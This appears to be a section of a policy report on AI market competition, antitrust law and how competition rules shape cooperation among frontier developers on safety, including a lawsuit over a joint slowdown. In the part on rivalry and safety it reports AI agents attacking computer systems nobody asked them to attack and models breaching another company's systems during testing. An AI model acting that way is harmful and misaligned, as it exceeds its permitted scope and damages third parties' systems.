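Google had answered such criticism before the brief appeared. In its May filing, it said that it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. When it announced its appeal in January, it said Mehta had given too little weight to the speed of innovation and the competition it faced, PYMNTS reported. This argument about innovation and competition is stronger for AI than for search, because OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enough from investors to match Google's models. But investors can lose patience,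 while Google's search business brings in more than $60 billion every quarter.

Economic Liberties' *Gemini's Rapid Rise Proves Google Antitrust Remedies Must Be Strengthened* describes another brief, which treats Gemini's growth as evidence that the remedy is too weak. Gemini's share of web visits rose from 5.6% in February 2025 to 28.6% in June 2026. But Google also released a much better model, Gemini 3, in November 2025, and we can't tell from visits alone how much of the growth came from a better product and how much from better placement. Economic Liberties expects the court to hear the appeal in early 2027.

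### The Apple–Google deal

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced that Gemini models would power Apple's AI features, including Siri, the voice assistant on every iPhone. Apple confirmed in June that the new Siri runs on them. Ramzanali and Thayer call this the "same tactic" as the companies' search deal, in which Google pays Apple roughly $20 billion a year to be Safari's default search engine.

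Apple's Gemini deal with Google resembles their search deal less than has been suggested. In search, Google pays Apple for access to its users. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a Gemini model, which would make Apple an ordinary customer buying a component. Apple also gives Siri users access to ChatGPT, so the deal doesn't shut OpenAI out completely.

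Still, the deal could reduce competition in other ways. Apple has the money to train a frontier model but may now have less reason to do so, much as Google's payments discouraged Apple from building a search engine. An investigator would also need to know whether Google receives any data from Siri conversations and whether the contract limits Apple's use of other companies' models.

The deal also shows why an analyst needs market shares for each layer. A person who asks Siri a question is using Apple's assistant and Google's model. Counting that person only as an Apple user would be right when measuring shares of consumer assistants, but it would miss Google's growing role as a supplier.

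### Open-weight models as a constraint

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. This could limit what frontier developers can charge. If OpenAI raised its API prices, a business could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers or pay any of several cloud companies to run it.

In December 2026 the best open model was about three months behind the best closed models. The Autorité de la concurrence notes that R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, already came close to the best models of its kind. But it warns that a company relying on open models might not stay competitive in the long run.

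Open-weight models are also easy to buy. The French authority checked five cloud platforms in June and found the open-weight models Llama 3, Mistral Small, Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss on all five. Google's closed Gemini 3 was available only on Google's own platform.

A small gap in quality between models doesn't guarantee much competition. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that Meta's Llama had 9% of business use in mid-2025 and DeepSeek only 1%, even though DeepSeek's release that January had drawn wide attention. Some companies won't use Chinese models for security reasons, and many businesses lack the engineers and hardware to run a model themselves.

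Prices also suggest that buyers do not regard all models as interchangeable, since some pay nearly 12 times as much for one model as they would for another. In July 2026 the list price for a million tokens of output ranged from $4.25 for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 to $50 for Claude Mythos 5, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026). But PitchBook also notes that the price per token is a poor guide to the cost of a finished task, because a cheap model may fail and have to try again. A business paying $50 per million tokens may therefore still be choosing the cheapest way to get the work done.

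One clear advantage of downloaded models is that the developer can't withdraw them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most capable models, then lifted the order a few weeks later. A French company that relied on those models had to find a substitute at once. Since then, customers outside the United States may have become more willing to accept a slightly weaker model they control.

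### Switching and changes of lead

Many customers already use more than one developer. The a16z report cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% must have used both. A company that buys both through the same cloud platform can move some of its work from one to the other without finding a new supplier.

Moving everything is harder because a business may have to retrain its staff, reconnect its software and wait for a contract to end. Consumers lose their saved conversations and whatever information the assistant has stored about them. Since March 2026, Anthropic has promoted a tool that reduces this loss. The user pastes in a prompt asking the old assistant to write out the information it has stored about them, then copies the answer into Claude. Google has added a similar tool to Gemini. The French authority warns that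 a rival could instruct its assistant to refuse such requests, and that the tools do little for someone who uses two assistants at once.

The leading developers' shares have nonetheless changed quickly. Menlo estimated that OpenAI had half of the business market at the end of 2023 and 27% of spending in 2025, while Anthropic's share of spending rose from 12% to 40%. Among consumers, ChatGPT's share of web visits fell from 76.5% in February 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026 and then recovered slightly. ChatGPT's visits barely changed in the year to October 2026, so it lost share mainly because its rivals attracted new usage.

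OpenAI's loss of share is good evidence that an early lead doesn't protect a developer for long. It is weaker evidence that new companies can enter, because most of that share went to Google and Anthropic. DeepSeek had 12.1% of web visits just after its launch and has 3.5% now. Perplexity has fallen below 1%. Anthropic grew from 1.4% to 11.7%, but it was founded in 2021 and had large investors, including Google.

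For a future case about API prices, the most useful evidence would be how customers respond when one developer's price changes. Developers change their prices often, and cloud companies that sell many models can see where each customer's spending goes next. An economist could use those records to estimate what share of sales the closed frontier models would lose to open-weight ones after a 5% price increase, and compare that share with the critical loss. At a 60% margin, the closed frontier models would be a market of their own unless they lost more than 7.7% of their sales.

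## How competition policy affects AI safety

Frontier developers may want to cooperate on safety by warning each other about dangerous flaws, testing their models in the same way, or slowing development together. Competition law is strictest about agreements between competitors, so a finding that two developers compete makes their agreements legally riskier.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists seven kinds of cooperation, including joint testing, accident reports, shared computing power and pauses in development. Felstead argues that developers may avoid even lawful cooperation because they fear an investigation.

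### Which developers count as competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both sell assistants and access to their models, so they are competitors whether or not search engines belong in the same market. Google competes with Anthropic too, but also supplies it with computing power. US courts are usually more lenient about agreements between a supplier and its customer than about agreements between competitors.

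The width of the market can also affect joint research on safety. The EU automatically exempts many joint research agreements between competitors if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25%. By Sensor Tower's count of monthly users, OpenAI and Anthropic have about 57% of a market for assistants. If the market also includes Google Search, their combined share of queries would be about 20%, assuming that ChatGPT gets 20 queries for every 100 on Google and that Claude's queries are in proportion to its users. A joint safety project might then qualify for the exemption. If Google joined the project, the three companies would be far over the limit in either market.

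US guidelines from 2000 set a similar 20% limit for many collaborations. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew them in December 2024 without a replacement, which left companies to rely on statutes and court decisions. Felstead was still calling for new guidance in November 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that some safety conversations between developers would need a narrow waiver.

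### How courts judge agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. US courts treat some of them, such as agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*. In these cases, the plaintiff doesn't have to define a market or prove harm, and the companies can't defend the agreement by pointing to its benefits.

Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show harm to competition, usually in a defined market. The companies can then point to benefits, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved them.

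Even under the rule of reason, companies can't argue that competition itself is dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on price competition among members by claiming that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers could still argue that an agreement gives customers a better product, but they would have trouble arguing that the public is safer when they compete less.

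Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition by their "object" or their "effect". If an agreement's object is to restrict competition, an authority doesn't have to prove its effects. But unlike the US *per se* rule, Article 101 allows companies to defend any agreement by showing that it meets four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place.

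### Sharing information about dangers

Warnings about specific dangers carry the least legal risk. Suppose OpenAI finds a prompt that gets its model to help design a pathogen, and tells Anthropic. Both companies fix the flaw and go on competing as before. A US court would probably apply the rule of reason, and a plaintiff would likely struggle to prove any harm. The exchange should be lawful in the EU for much the same reason.

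A warning to a competitor about a safety flaw can create legal risk if it also reveals commercial plans. If OpenAI warns Anthropic about a flaw and adds that it is in a model OpenAI will release in March, Anthropic learns when it will face stronger competition and may delay its own model. EU authorities can treat an exchange of future commercial plans as a restriction by object. Developers can reduce the risk by leaving out release dates, prices and customers, and by keeping the information away from sales staff.

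Safety is another reason to leave out how capable the new model is. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In that model, danger increases when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because they can tell when cutting precautions might win the race.

A third party can pass on warnings instead. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes that few details are public, so outsiders can't easily check what the members exchange. CGTN (2026) reported in June that a US executive order directed three agencies to set up a voluntary clearinghouse with industry for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities.

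### Setting common testing standards

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Neither company restricted what the other could sell, so the exercise raised little legal risk. Felstead points out that the tests covered only models already released, so any warning would come late.

A common standard can do more harm because it can keep a product off the market. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a fire-safety association's meeting with supporters, who voted down a proposal to approve plastic pipes. The Supreme Court allowed the plastic-pipe maker's antitrust claim. AI developers could do something similar with a safety test that costs $10 million to run. OpenAI and Google could easily afford it, but a small open-weight developer might not be able to, even if its model was safe.

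US courts usually apply the rule of reason to standards. A 1993 statute, extended in 2004, guarantees this treatment for standards organisations, but not for the companies that take part in them. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard generally raises no concern if anyone affected can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary and every company can use the standard on fair terms.

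Those conditions rule out much of what would make a safety standard effective. Developers who only publish their results on a common test can each still decide what to release, but an agreement not to release any model that fails is also an agreement to limit output.

Governments can test models without any agreement between rivals. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But government tests can favour large companies if those companies see the tests in advance and can prepare for them. In August Nolan (2026) reported complaints from smaller developers that the White House was keeping its testing framework private after reviewing it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others.

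### Agreeing to delay or limit a release

A joint slowdown carries the most legal risk. Felstead examines four versions of a plan that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under the plan, developers would pause when any of their models showed dangerous capabilities, investigate the problem, and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds.

| Version | Why a developer pauses | Likely treatment in the US |
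| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary pause | It decides to, perhaps under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | It promised its rivals that it would | Considerable risk of being illegal *per se* |
| Mutual auditor | It promised a shared auditor to pause if any developer's model failed | Uncertain; an argument for the rule of reason |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation requires it | Lawful |

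The auditor provides only limited legal protection, because each developer signs its separate contract knowing that the others have made the same promise. In 2015 a US appeals court found that Apple had organised an illegal price-fixing agreement among book publishers through separate contracts with each of them. An auditor that applied objective tests and had no discretion would be in a better position than Apple, which wanted to sell e-books, but the developers would still be limiting their output together.

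The closest European case to an AI safety pause is from 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel cars' exhaust gases better than the law required. The Commission treated this limit on technical development as a restriction by object. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. A safety pause would also be an agreement among competitors not to improve their products as quickly as they could, although it would be intended to make products safer, while the carmakers' agreement made theirs dirtier.

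Developers could defend a pause under the four EU conditions if it was short, responded to a specific danger and ended when they had dealt with it. They might still find it difficult to show that consumers received a fair share of the benefit. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, the benefits of an environmental agreement to society count only to the extent that they reach consumers in the relevant market. If the same approach applied to AI, the benefit of preventing a cyberattack on a hospital would count only to the extent that it reached the assistants' users.

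### The lawsuit over slowing AI development

These questions are now before a US court. On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to "unchecked AI progress". He acknowledged that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four largest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

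Six days later, four subscribers to AI assistants sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies' leaders publicly agreed to the slowdown. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

The plaintiffs' evidence consists of public statements and press reports. Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also agreed and said two days later that the company would not wait for an antitrust exemption. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

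Public agreement with an essay doesn't prove that the companies made commitments to each other. US law also generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for new rules, even if those rules would reduce competition. The weeks of joint work may be more important. If the companies discussed test methods, the court would probably apply the rule of reason. If they discussed how fast to release new models, the plaintiffs would have a much stronger case.

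*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that subscribers pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. The plaintiffs can't point to a price increase, and they concede that the slowdown has not yet affected the products on sale. The companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is on 23 December.

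Courts sometimes decline to apply the *per se* rule to a kind of agreement they have little experience with. If that happens here, the plaintiffs will probably have to define a market, and open-weight models could become important because the best of them is only about three months behind the closed models. If the four companies slowed down for much longer than that, customers could switch to developers outside the agreement. That would reduce the harm to customers, but also the safety benefit, because another developer would soon release an equally capable model.

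### What governments have done

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord is "morally binding" and leaves room for later legislation. Basu (2026) summarised the terms more critically, as "police yourselves", in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

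The accord doesn't exempt anyone from antitrust law, because only Congress can do that. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that even tacit approval by officials would not have given them immunity. The accord's commitments carry little antitrust risk anyway, because a company that hires an auditor doesn't restrict what it or anyone else can sell. An agreement to slow down would need more protection than a voluntary accord can give.

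In June, Representative Bob Latta proposed an antitrust exemption. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) would have let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and loss of human control. It would also have let them coordinate a delay in training or release if they first told the Attorney General and the FTC the risk and the extent of the delay. The *Buist* plaintiffs said in September that Congress had enacted no exemption.

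The exemption in Latta's draft would have given companies limited protection. They would have had to prove in court that they had acted in good faith and almost entirely for safety. They could have lost the protection if either agency decided that they were acting in bad faith or unreasonably restricting competition. The draft also had a weakness for the public, because it required notice but not approval and kept the notices secret. Customers might not have known that a product was late because its maker had agreed to delay it.

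*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse". A legal requirement to pause would avoid much of the problem, since a company that obeys the law isn't making an agreement with its rivals. The EU's AI Act already takes this approach to testing by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed US legislation that would include testing, audits and limits on how fast AI can improve itself.

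### Whether rivalry makes AI more or less safe

The safety argument against competition is that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. The best evidence comes from inside the companies. In July 2026, senior employees of several developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The signatories see this pressure up close, but some work for companies that would benefit from a joint slowdown.

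Amodei also cites an incident in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He says similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic. These incidents are good evidence that developers don't fully control their models, but weaker evidence that competition is the cause, because a monopolist using the same methods might have had the same accidents.

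A sole AI developer could slow down without anyone's permission, but nobody else would have the skill and computing power to check its work closely, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for each other in 2025. Its mistakes would also reach more people. If nearly every business relied on one AI model, a hidden flaw in it could cause trouble similar to that of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

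Having several developers protects against safety failures only if they make different mistakes. Nolan reports that by August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that their models had breached another company's systems during safety testing. Common testing standards could make shared mistakes more likely, because developers relying on the same test would all miss any danger it failed to detect.

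Competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then become more interested in that practice. This is plausible, but Amodei is a chief executive who benefits if people believe it, and he gives no figures. He also accepts that competition can push companies to do less on safety, and that the race to the top works best when the most safety-conscious company is in the lead.

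In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that an uncontrolled race is dangerous but objects to letting the leading companies regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace. A limit on progress could help whoever is ahead when it starts, even if the safety concerns behind it are sincere.

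None of this evidence supports a general rule that more competitors make AI safer or more dangerous. The effect probably depends on whether customers, employees or regulators can tell which companies are careful. If they can't, a company that spends money on safety gets little in return.

### Whether safety can count as quality

In principle, safety is part of a product's quality, so an economist could use a small decline in an assistant's safety as the SSNDQ, the quality-based version of the hypothetical-monopolist test. However, the results would often be misleading.

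As with accuracy, users won't leave over a decline in safety they don't notice. If OpenAI saved money by cutting its tests for misuse in cyberattacks, ChatGPT would probably qualify as a market by itself, even if its users would quickly switch to Gemini over slower answers.

Telling users that a company has weakened its assistant's safeguards might not solve the problem, because much of the harm falls on other people. If weaker safeguards let a criminal use the assistant to attack a hospital, the patients suffer whether or not they use it themselves. A user who only wants help with a letter has little reason to switch. Users who learn that an assistant is inaccurate, by contrast, would at least want to avoid its mistakes.

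Some users see safeguards as a defect, because an assistant that refuses dangerous requests will sometimes refuse harmless ones too, and extra checks can make it slower. If a developer weakened its safeguards, use might go up. A court that treated increased use as proof of better quality would then credit the developer for making its product more dangerous.

The test would work better with business customers. A bank may ask for audit results before it buys access to a model, and it faces the consequences if the model leaks customers' data. Researchers could show independent audit results to a random half of business buyers and see whether those buyers avoided the developers that did badly. The audits promised under the White House accord could provide such results if the companies published them.

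The *Buist* plaintiffs treat the speed of improvement as a form of quality. If that is allowed, the companies can argue that safety is also a form of quality, and that customers gained more from safer models than they lost from waiting. The companies would need evidence of what customers value. After *Professional Engineers*, they couldn't rely on the argument that faster competition would endanger the public.

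### Sharing data without spreading it too widely

Competition authorities sometimes make a dominant company share data so that rivals can catch up. Each additional recipient may increase competition, but is also another place from which the data can leak. Suppose every recipient has a 1% chance of a serious leak each year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one serious leak in a year is then almost 10% with 10 recipients and 26% with 30. If most of the gain in competition comes from the first few serious rivals, opening access to everyone could add a lot of risk for little benefit.

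Strict conditions favour large companies, which can meet them most easily. The US and EU orders that make Google share search data limit who can receive it and require security checks. OpenAI can afford an auditor and a secure data centre, but a start-up may not be able to. An authority could reduce this problem by letting approved companies analyse the data on a supervised system instead of giving each a copy.

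The trade-off would be harder in a case against a dominant AI developer. Search data can reveal private facts about people, but a model's weights could give a criminal or hostile government the model itself, with the safeguards removed, and nobody could take them back. Latta's amendment lists dangers that companies could cooperate to prevent, including unauthorised copying of weights and systematic querying to copy a model's abilities. A competition authority might see similar access as a way to help rivals. For a frontier model, it would probably be safer to order the developer to sell API access on fair terms than to share its weights, because the developer could still monitor use and cut off a customer who misused the model.

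Sharing information about dangers raises the same difficulty. If developers tell only the largest companies about a new way around safeguards, smaller developers stay exposed, but telling everyone also informs people who would use it. Developers could give the details first to companies whose models have the flaw, whatever their size, and publish them once those companies have had time to fix it. Security researchers already handle software flaws much the same way.
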